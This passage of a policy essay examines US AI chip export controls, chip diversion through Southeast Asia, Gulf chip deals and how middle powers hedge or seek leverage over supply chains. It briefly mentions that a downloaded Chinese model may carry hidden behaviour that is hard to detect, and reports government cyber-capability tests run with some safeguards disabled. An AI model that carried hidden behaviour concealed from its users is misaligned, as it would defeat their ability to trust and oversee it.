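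The smuggling argument was a better case for closer monitoring of Malaysia than for a quota on Portugal, because known diversion cases had mostly run through Southeast Asia and the Gulf. The argument about location applies to any host country, including Portugal, but 50,000 H100s is a cautious limit. xAI, an American company, was already running a cluster about twice that size in Tennessee.

The quotas also gave Washington bargaining power, since a government that wanted more chips could sign an agreement and double its allowance. Critics, including Nvidia, thought buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers instead. In early 2025 this was more a long-term concern, because Chinese companies could not make enough accelerators for their own market.

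### Withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. BIS said the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Morrison Foerster cites protests from industry, partners and allies as background to the decision. It is hard to know how much the allies influenced it, because Nvidia and other American companies also wanted the rule gone, and the new administration was about to announce large chip sales to Gulf states.

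The rule's text stayed in the regulations after BIS stopped enforcing it. For the next 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, since some only restated older BIS guidance. When BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, it deleted the control on model weights but kept its claim to worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made accelerators.

### Diversion through third countries

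Controlled chips can reach a Chinese company through another country when a trading company buys servers, declares that they are for its own data centre, and ships them on. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would end up using servers that had gone to Malaysia.

A Chinese company can also rent chips located abroad over the internet. Until November 2026 this was usually legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the American law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power through a cloud was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent out chips to a company in Shanghai that could not lawfully have imported them.

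Singapore attracts suspicion partly because of how companies do their accounts. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about 18 percent of its revenue but shipped less than 2 percent of its goods there. Most of that gap is probably innocent, since many multinationals handle their purchasing through Singapore, but this practice also makes a dishonest order harder to notice.

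The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore, changed American policy. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) describes allegations that the company used regional subsidiaries to pass more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials raided its Jakarta subsidiary at the FBI's request and found unused server racks without the processors, which suggests that the processors were never installed there.

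At an assumed $35,000 per chip, $7.5 billion would buy about 214,000 accelerators, more than the diffusion rule's quotas for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia combined. If the allegations are right, enforcing those quotas would probably have exposed the scheme or forced Megaspeed to apply for approval, but the same quotas would have served no purpose in Portugal.

BIS released its new rule in late 2026.

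### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five newly listed countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The licence requirement also applies when accelerators change owners inside those countries. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

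The exemption for American-owned companies depends on monthly reports to BIS. According to *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026), the reports list the equipment, its computing power, the quantities and everyone involved in the deal.

BIS no longer has quotas to allocate, but the exemption puts local companies, and those from America's closest allies in Europe and Japan, at a disadvantage to American companies, at least in these five countries. Under the diffusion rule, a Dutch or Japanese cloud company could have applied for the same universal approval as Amazon. Under the 2026 rule, it needs a licence to put chips in Singapore, while Amazon does not.

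BIS also closed much of the rental route with a control that applies worldwide. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company at one site. Their combined TPP is 7.9 million, so the operator needs no licence on account of that customer. If it rents the same company 300 more at a second site, and the two sites share work over a network, the total is 12.7 million and suppliers need a licence to send chips for that use. If the chips are already in place, the operator has to apply. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

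Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so a Chinese video app can keep renting chips in Johor to choose which clips to show. To train a chatbot on them above the limit, it would have to rent from an operator with a licence.

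Chip designers in the five countries face new obstacles too. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are data-centre accelerators unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise, and it has reduced the ways to show this when the designer is in a country subject to licence requirements. A Singaporean start-up that orders an advanced processor from TSMC for a product unrelated to data centres may therefore find it harder than a Dutch one to overcome this presumption.

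BIS threatens governments as well as companies. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond by restricting their exports to the United States, requiring new licences for chips, or lowering their status in the American export control system. It can also put people and companies on the Entity List or temporarily cut them off from American goods. Countries other than the five listed, such as the Netherlands or the UAE, could face the same penalties if Washington decided that they were ignoring evasion. The word "tolerate" gives American officials wide discretion in making that decision.

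BIS attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A week earlier, the Commerce Department had faced heavy criticism for doing too little about smuggling.

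### Whether the tiers have come back

The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule because it ranked countries, and 18 months later it began treating five of them as a separate group. Five countries and their neighbours have had these positions since 2023:

| | October 2023 | Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No licence | Partner | No licence |
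| Poland | No licence | Quota | No licence |
| Singapore | No licence | Quota | Licence, unless the buyer is American-owned |
| UAE | Licence | Quota | Licence |
| China | Licence, refusal by default | Licence, refusal by default | Licence, case by case for some chips |

The table covers sales to ordinary local buyers. A Chinese-owned company needs a licence in every column, wherever it is.

In practice there are now four levels, because the exemption for American companies applies only in the five newly listed countries. An American cloud company needs a licence for its data centre in Abu Dhabi but not for one in Kuala Lumpur. On paper, that leaves the UAE worse off than Malaysia, but the UAE has a separate agreement with Washington on chip supplies, which may matter more than its place on the list.

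Defenders of the 2026 rule can point to real differences from the January 2025 rule, which restricted chip exports by default and exempted 18 partners. BIS has set no quota, and it has returned to the older approach in which chips move freely unless a country is on a list. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel can buy as they did before. BIS's stated reason is also narrower. It is worried about where the chips end up and who uses them, and the rule does nothing to keep large clusters out of allied countries.

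I would still call this a ranking, because BIS sorts countries by how much it trusts them, gives better terms to companies of one nationality, and threatens to lower the status of governments that displease it. Listed countries also know less about their terms than they did in 2025, when the diffusion rule specified how many chips they could import and what they would gain by signing an agreement. Singapore now has to negotiate to find out what it will get for cooperating.

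Politics as well as evidence seems to have influenced the choice of countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put off adding Singapore several times until his department was criticized, according to a Semafor report cited in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026). Singapore's risk of diversion had presumably not changed much in the week he agreed to add it. The evidence for listing Brazil is even thinner. Queiroz found that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no example of chips being diverted through Brazil, and describes the listing as preventive.

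### How the five governments answered

Malaysia had the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Three days before the rule came out, its trade ministry was checking with customs whether chips had been re-exported and, if so, whether that had been lawful. Two days after the announcement, the government told data centres to comply. It had little choice, because it had promised in its October 2025 trade agreement to align with American export controls.

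Thailand was just as accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was prepared for the rule and did not want Thailand to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. She promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesia was more neutral, reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment, although its police had already helped the FBI with the Megaspeed raid.

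Singapore cooperated while defending itself. Its ministries said on 17 November that they took the country's reputation seriously and did not condone companies that used Singapore to break other countries' laws. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said she wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, as Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Washington listed Singapore for failing to stop smuggling, but Singapore's home affairs ministry had complained that the FBI and the US Justice Department did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests.

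On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore were using the chips, and said he did not want companies to use the country to get around American controls. He also said that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). These positions are legally compatible, because Singapore can prosecute a company for lying to a supplier without making a breach of American rules a crime in itself. Washington could still regard that as tolerating evasion.

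So far American officials have sounded pleased. The US and Singapore had agreed by 18 November to follow up on arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). On 1 December the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, Jacob Helberg, praised Singapore's cooperation and said, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," but he did not offer to take the country off the list. A few days earlier, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, had said the government could not confirm whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers there.

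Brazil's government said only that it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Its science ministry plans to spend around 1 billion reais on a public supercomputer meant to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign computing power. The machine could need thousands of accelerators, and BIS makes no exception for public buyers, so the government may now need an American licence to build it. Singapore can offer Washington inspections and a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, but Brazil has no comparable case to prosecute, so it is less clear what it could do to get off the list.

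## Bargaining for chips and hedging against loss of access

Countries that depend on American accelerators can protect their supply by bargaining, offering Washington something it wants in return for chips or an exemption. They can also hedge by keeping a second source or partner in case Washington cuts off the first.

Most governments both bargain and hedge, because a buyer with another supplier can ask for better terms. But a country can also lose its hedge by bargaining, because Washington usually wants the buyer to drop its Chinese partners, and those partners are often the only second source available.

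Governments have offered investment in the United States, land and energy for American data centres, security checks on those data centres, minerals, and a break with Chinese suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has offered nearly all of these.

### What Abu Dhabi paid

After the Biden administration extended its chip controls to the Gulf in late 2023, Emirati and Saudi projects stalled and Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few limits on their use, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*. The Trump administration later justified its Gulf deals partly by claiming that China would sell the region AI chips if the United States did not. China probably could not have supplied many. The law and policy journal Just Security cites reports that the Chinese foundry SMIC made about 200,000 of Huawei's 910B chips in a year. Washington was discussing up to 500,000 better chips a year for the UAE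 alone.

Most of the bargaining concerned G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government. Its concessions came in stages:

- **2024:** G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company.
- **2025:** the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than two and a half times its annual economic output.
- **February 2026:** G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres.
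- **2026:** G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

The United States and the United Arab Emirates signed their AI agreement in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* notes that Emirati ties to China had limited the country's access to chips under Biden. The plan included a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with a one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE. G42 would build the cluster, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the diffusion rule would have allowed. Under that rule, even an approved Emirati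 company could have had only about 140,000 Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips in the country by the end of 2027.

American officials still controlled the pace of exports. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 in November 2025, six months after the agreement. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a joint working group tied continued access to "demonstrable security compliance".

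BIS then loosened the rules considerably on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive accelerators without a licence. The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Microsoft therefore needs no licence for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but a smaller American cloud company still does, as do Emirati state-owned companies that BIS has not approved. BIS cited Emirati help in the war with Iran, Emirati investments in the United States and the UAE's own export controls as reasons for the change.

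The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. BIS expects both to have become American companies by then. If they have not, they will have to apply to keep the approval. Abu Dhabi has backed G42 to build its own AI industry, so selling most of the company to Americans would give up part of what it wanted the chips for.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that Washington got little in return. They find no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. They also note that people close to Trump have benefited from Emirati connections, and think a later administration could reverse the decision.

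Their criticism is fair for July 2026, but G42 had made its main concessions on China earlier. They also warned that ending licences would remove the American limits on Chinese companies renting chips in the UAE. The worldwide rule of November 2026 closed much of that gap, because BIS kept its end-use controls even for approved buyers.

American doubts about G42 persist. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report about a 2022 American intelligence assessment. According to the assessment, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that helped improve Chinese missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory".

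### Promises and deliveries in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia has bargained in much the same way through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the kingdom raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion, according to Newsio (2025). The new pledge is close to the country's annual economic output, and a scholar quoted by Newsio said the Saudis might never invest that much.

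The chip figures should be read with the same caution. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain announced plans for 600,000 Nvidia chips on the day Washington authorised 35,000.

| | Announced | Authorised | In place or scheduled by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus; up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year | 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025; no fixed limit for approved buyers since July 2026 | First chips delivered by May 2026; two buildings finished, for 200 MW |
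| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips; a 500 MW data centre with xAI | 35,000 chips for Humain in November 2025 | AMD accelerators running; about 27,000 Nvidia chips scheduled |
| Qatar | | 300,000 chips in November 2026 | |

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* expected the first 500 megawatts in Abu Dhabi during 2026. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, describes two buildings as complete. Together they are designed for 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned campus. Humain's plans imply about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 200 megawatts could run roughly 64,000 chips, and the full campus about 1.6 million.

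Approved buyers in the UAE no longer face a limit on the number of chips, so construction is probably now a bigger constraint than licensing. Leber and colleagues add that G42 lacks the staff and capacity of the big American cloud companies, and that companies will hesitate to build in the region during a war.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain has scheduled 27,000 Nvidia chips, less than 5 percent of the 600,000 it announced, although its customers were already using AMD chips by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

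Much of this computing power is not for local use. Humain's 84-megawatt expansion includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Up to 200,000 of Qatar's 300,000 chips will go into data centres owned by American companies, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The Gulf states will earn money from these sites and could in theory seize them, but American managers will decide who uses most of the chips.

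The arrangements also depend on American politics. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, supporters of tighter chip controls in Congress used the turmoil to press for their bills. Huang soon returned to his post. Analysts told Hancock that Nvidia's existing Gulf contracts would probably hold, because they rest on agreements between governments.

### Malaysia

Malaysia could not offer investment on the Gulf's scale, and it was under suspicion because chips were reaching China through its territory. It has bargained mainly by promising to follow American rules.

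In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans to install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, which would have been their first deployment outside China. BIS had warned companies days earlier that using such chips could break American law, and the Malaysian government withdrew the announcement almost immediately.

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. The chips were not on Malaysia's own control list, so the ministry used a general clause in its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The clause obliges anyone who knows or suspects that someone will misuse a shipment to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

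The permit gave Malaysian customs officers legal grounds to stop shipments that only American law had previously restricted. It did not affect Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysian data centres, because those chips never left the country. Singapore has relied more on its fraud laws and on offering inspections to American officials.

Malaysia went further in its trade agreement with Washington that October. Besides promising to align with American export controls, it agreed not to ban or cap exports of rare earths and other critical minerals to the United States. Washington set its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted some products.

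About a year later BIS put Malaysia on its licence list anyway. There was serious evidence of smuggling through Malaysia, so the listing does not prove that Washington ignored Malaysia's cooperation. But Malaysia got less for changing its law than the UAE got for its money, land and military help. No Malaysian company has a general approval like G42's, even a temporary one.

### American AI as a package

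Washington also wants partners to use other American technology as well as its chips. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created a programme to export complete AI systems. Each package contains hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and federal agencies can help to finance it. The New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* explains that officials hope to make countries dependent on American technology before China can reach them. They remember how Huawei's telephone networks spread around the world and how American companies struggled to compete.

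The UAE has bought a large part of the package while keeping Chinese technology in the rest of its AI industry. G42 works with American companies, and the government funds separate research institutes that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of these models, K2 Think, builds on Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers trained and tested it on chips from the American company Cerebras, and it runs in G42's data centres. The country still uses Huawei equipment in its 5G network, and Alibaba has opened a new data centre there.

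This suggests the UAE gave up Chinese partners only where American officials were paying attention. Emirati investors are also backing a European alternative. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has increased its stake in a data-centre project near Paris that will serve the French developer Mistral.

### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

By January 2026, Pax Silica had added Qatar and the UAE to its seven founding signatories, while the EU attended only as a guest (Kara 2026, *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’*). France at first opposed EU membership, but the EU signed in late June 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories by September.

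The non-binding declaration commits signatories only to cooperate on minerals, chips, computing power, infrastructure and models, and does not guarantee anyone chips. Singapore and Qatar had both signed it, but the United States began requiring licences for Singapore and, four days later, approved 300,000 chips for Qatar.

In January, Kara expected Washington to use Pax Silica as a reference point in export control talks without formally requiring anyone to follow it. A draft letter from the US State Department, which Reuters reported on 14 August, would go further. The letter, addressed to the 35 governments that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June, describes signing Pax Silica as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it, and the State Department declined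 to comment.

The likely target was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica. This is a sensible hedge for a country that borders China and Russia and has minerals Washington wants. If Washington forced a choice and Kazakhstan stayed in the Chinese organisation, it would lose American goodwill but no legal right to chips, because Pax Silica gives it none.

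The draft could cause more difficulty for Japan, South Korea and the EU, which have not joined the Chinese organisation. It does not mention China, so American officials could also apply it to an AI project that middle powers set up among themselves. Brookings sees this as the main question the draft raises. But a threat to exclude a member from a non-binding group is weak unless Washington links it to chips or tariffs. The draft may also never have become policy.

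### National computing on American chips

The simplest hedge is to buy accelerators and run them domestically. When the United States suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, a ministry running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept working.

Most national projects still depend on the United States for hardware. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories. Its planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If estimates of Rubin's speed are right, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the diffusion rule, in about 12 days. That is a lot of computing power for one national project, but the US government could refuse to license the next order.

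Abu Dhabi has a similar project. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes a cluster that is "sovereign" mainly in the sense that an Emirati company runs it.

Chips that a country already has would keep working if Washington stopped new sales, so a national cluster offers temporary protection against a cutoff. But those chips would quickly fall behind newer ones. A Rubin chip has nearly nine times the processing performance of the H100, which Nvidia introduced about four years earlier.

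Training models as good as the leaders' would be much harder for a country. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. After five years at that rate, a programme would need between 32 and about 525 times its original budget to keep up. They conclude that most states can realistically control where and how they run models, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

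### Chinese open-weight models as insurance

Nobody can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded, so open-weight models are the cheapest protection against losing access to American ones. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026.

British and American government testers compared its hacking abilities with those of leading closed models. The comparison also matters for defence, because finding weaknesses before an attacker does takes much of the same skill.

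| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program, 41 recent browser flaws | None | About 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full network attacks completed, out of ten | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would probably get less from those models. Even so, a country that relied on Kimi K3 for cyber defence would be clearly worse off than one with the best American models. For translating documents or answering citizens' questions, the difference would matter much less.

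Running an open-weight model still requires chips. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so just loading it takes about 20 H200s, which hold 141 gigabytes each. That is a small order for a national computing project, and a country could stockpile that many in advance.

The greater risk is political. Woodward and Rogoyski find that open-weight models are both more capable and more exposed to politics than people usually assume. Washington could press its allies not to use Chinese models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. American limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies may also slow the next generation of Chinese models. In any of these cases, a government keeps the models it has already downloaded but may not get better ones.

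Using a Chinese model also carries a security risk, because it is hard to check a model for hidden behaviour. Running it on local machines keeps the data at home but does not remove that risk.

### Pooling money and machines

Countries could share the cost of computing that none can afford by itself. The EU is trying this with its AI "gigafactories". On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, backed by as much as 10 billion euros of EU and national money, and it hopes to attract at least 20 billion more from private investors. Five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, about 20 times the planned public and private funding for the gigafactories.

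Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. The three would share large training runs and agree to buy from one another. They could also buy accelerators together and keep a reserve, which would protect them for a while if Washington stopped sales. Brookings estimates that a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

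In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) prefers small groups of countries that each supply a different part. Liu's example is the optical components for AI chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each make something the others need. A group like this costs much less than a joint training programme, but it would not give its members a frontier model if Washington withdrew access to American ones.

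Pooling also makes countries depend on each other, and middle powers use export controls too. South Korea responded to Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemical exports by building up its own suppliers. Before a crisis, governments that share a reserve of accelerators would have to agree on rules for who may use it.

### What Galileo suggests

Europe faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. In the 1990s it relied on GPS, which the American military runs. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, and European governments worried that Washington might degrade GPS or switch it off in a crisis. In 2002 EU ministers approved Galileo, a separate system under civilian control.

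Washington objected to Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system, partly because one of its planned signals overlapped with a new American military signal, so jamming Galileo in a war could have disrupted American forces too. The two sides settled this in 2004 and made their civilian signals compatible. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, eight years later than planned and at a cost of roughly 10 billion euros, mostly public money.

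The United States has never cut Europe off from GPS, but that does not mean Galileo was a waste. A duplicate is worth building if it costs less than the losses it can be expected to prevent:

value of a duplicate = chance of denial × cost of denial × share of that cost the duplicate prevents

Suppose a government thinks there is a one in five chance of losing access over ten years, and that the loss would cost 20 billion euros. A duplicate would be worth up to 3.6 billion euros if it prevented nine-tenths of the damage, but only 0.8 billion if it prevented a fifth.

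Galileo scores well on the last term because it does nearly everything GPS does, and a navigation system does not become obsolete within a few years. It is also useful while GPS remains available, since receivers that use both systems are more accurate. The chance of being denied access to GPS was probably low.

AI is nearly the reverse of GPS. The June 2026 order showed that Washington will cut off its allies, so the risk of losing access is higher than it ever was with GPS. But a national cluster of Nvidia chips cannot replace Nvidia, and matching the frontier would need a rapidly growing budget. On this test, most middle powers can justify a modest cluster, a stock of spare chips and a few downloaded models. Few could justify trying to train frontier models alone, and a joint attempt would need far more money than governments have so far committed.

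Galileo also shows that a country can lose access to a hedge it shares with others. Britain helped pay for the system, then lost access to its encrypted government signal when it left the EU. Ministers considered building a British alternative, estimated to cost 3 to 5 billion pounds, but abandoned the idea in 2020.

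## Whether control of a supply bottleneck gives leverage

A stock of chips and a few downloaded models would help a country cope if Washington cut it off, but the country could also give Washington a reason not to. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* advises middle powers to build influence at a few points in the supply chain, because they would be less likely to gain it by trying to own the whole chain. According to Dylan, former British prime minister Rishi Sunak has suggested an "ASML strategy" along these lines.

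The reasoning behind this advice has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A middle power controls an input that a leading power cannot replace.
2. Losing the input would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power could endure the leading power's retaliation.
4. The middle power's government can direct the company that makes the input.
5. The leading power will therefore adjust its decisions to avoid losing the input.

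A middle power can gain leverage without cutting off supplies, as long as the leading power believes it might. But if any of the four premises is false, either a cutoff would not hurt the leading power or the leading power would not believe the threat.

### Hubs and rules

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) presents the best-known theory of this kind of pressure. Farrell and Newman observe that global networks grow around a few hubs because each new user gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) and watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell).

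Farrell and Newman compared SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, with the internet. The United States and its allies together had the laws and agencies to make SWIFT hand over data and to cut countries off from it. Washington could also make American internet companies hand over data, but it had no comparable institutions for cutting other states off from the internet. A government therefore needs both a hub on its territory and the legal means to command it. Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States, the EU and increasingly China could do this well, and that other states could at most be disruptive.

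Susan Strange, a British scholar of the world economy, distinguished relational power, which is getting someone to do what they otherwise would not, from structural power, which is "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). She traced structural power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. A Dutch minister who refuses ASML a licence is using relational power. Washington used structural power when it decided that American law covers any machine containing almost any modern chip, because every Dutch minister now has to work within that rule. The United States is strong in all four areas, while the Netherlands is strong in one part of production.

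### ASML

The premise that the supplier is hard to replace clearly holds for ASML. Inside an EUV machine's light source, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts. Canon has tried for years to stamp circuit patterns onto wafers instead of projecting them, but the stamps wear out too quickly for the most advanced chips.

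The United States controls inputs that ASML cannot replace, including Cymer's light source. ASML also makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and the machines contain chips that American companies designed with American software. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to American customers, the US government could block exports of the light source from California, and ASML could then not finish an EUV machine for any customer.

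Halting ASML's sales would also hurt the Netherlands sooner than the United States. ASML had net sales of 28.3 billion euros in 2024 and spent 16 billion on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so the Dutch economy would suffer at once. American companies would feel the effects more slowly because chip factories would still have the machines they already own. Most American-designed accelerators come from Taiwan, so to put pressure on Nvidia, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC, a customer that had done nothing to them. Refusing to service machines would work faster than refusing to sell them, but it would also hit Taiwan first.

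Washington could also retaliate outside the chip industry, by restricting Dutch access to American finance or raising doubts about military protection. One of Dylan's interviewees thought the Dutch had never been willing to risk using ASML as leverage. Another doubted that they would win a cycle of retaliation.

The Dutch government has broad legal power over ASML's exports. Its rules on immersion machines cover every destination outside the EU, including the United States, so the minister could hold up some deliveries without a new statute, though refusing an ally on security grounds would be hard to justify. The government's political position is weaker. The blogger guywj points out in *The Limits of Leverage* that Western governments have no established way to enlist their leading companies in such contests. According to ORF Middle East, the Dutch government has also launched Project Beethoven,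 a 2.51-billion-euro plan to keep ASML from expanding abroad. Because it is paying to keep the company's growth at home, it will hesitate to order ASML to give up its best customers.

Dylan's interviews suggest that Washington never took the possibility of Dutch retaliation seriously, since none of the former American officials interviewed gave it as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule. Officials may not like to admit that an ally worried them, but these officials readily gave other reasons for holding back. The Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from the United States, so the interviews suggest only that having ASML was not enough by itself to make Washington careful.

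From this Dylan derives three conditions for leverage:

- The middle power controls a chokepoint that leading powers cannot easily substitute.
- Losing access costs the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
- The middle power can withstand escalation, in the same supply chain or elsewhere, for long enough to matter.

These match the first three premises. Dylan does not treat control over the company as a separate condition, but the interviews give a reason to do so, since ASML's chief executive and the Dutch government blamed each other when American officials complained about shipments to China. In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) similarly argue that the strategies of larger powers (America, China and Europe) follow from each one's constitution and legal institutions.

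The Netherlands could also withhold its agreement to restrict sales to China. Once American law could cover the same machines, that agreement helped Washington avoid a dispute but was not essential. An article published by Bond University argues that the power to withhold agreement gives the Netherlands, not the United States, control of the most important lever in the AI contest. That would be true if Washington had needed Dutch consent.

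### German mirrors, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory

The German company Zeiss has a monopoly on the mirrors in EUV machines, which need mirrors because glass absorbs the light. Each mirror has hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser for Cymer's light source, so the American part of the machine depends on a German one.

But ASML is the only customer for these mirrors. Stopping deliveries would end that business immediately, while American chip designers would notice only after ASML had run out of mirrors and chipmakers had begun to go without new machines. The German government would also struggle to stop deliveries, because shipments from Germany to the Netherlands stay inside the EU's single market and would not normally need an export licence.

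Japan's position is better in some ways. JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo together dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that carries the circuit pattern. Unlike a lithography machine, photoresist gets used up, so a shortage would begin as soon as stocks ran out. It is also cheap compared with the chips it helps to make, so withholding it would cost Japan much less in lost sales than it would cost customers in lost production.

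Japan is highly vulnerable to American retaliation. It relies on American troops and the American nuclear guarantee for protection against China and North Korea, and the United States is one of its largest export markets. In 2025 it committed to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a tariff deal. Nothing public suggests that Japan raised photoresist in those talks, and the size of the commitment suggests that its position in chemicals gave it little leverage.

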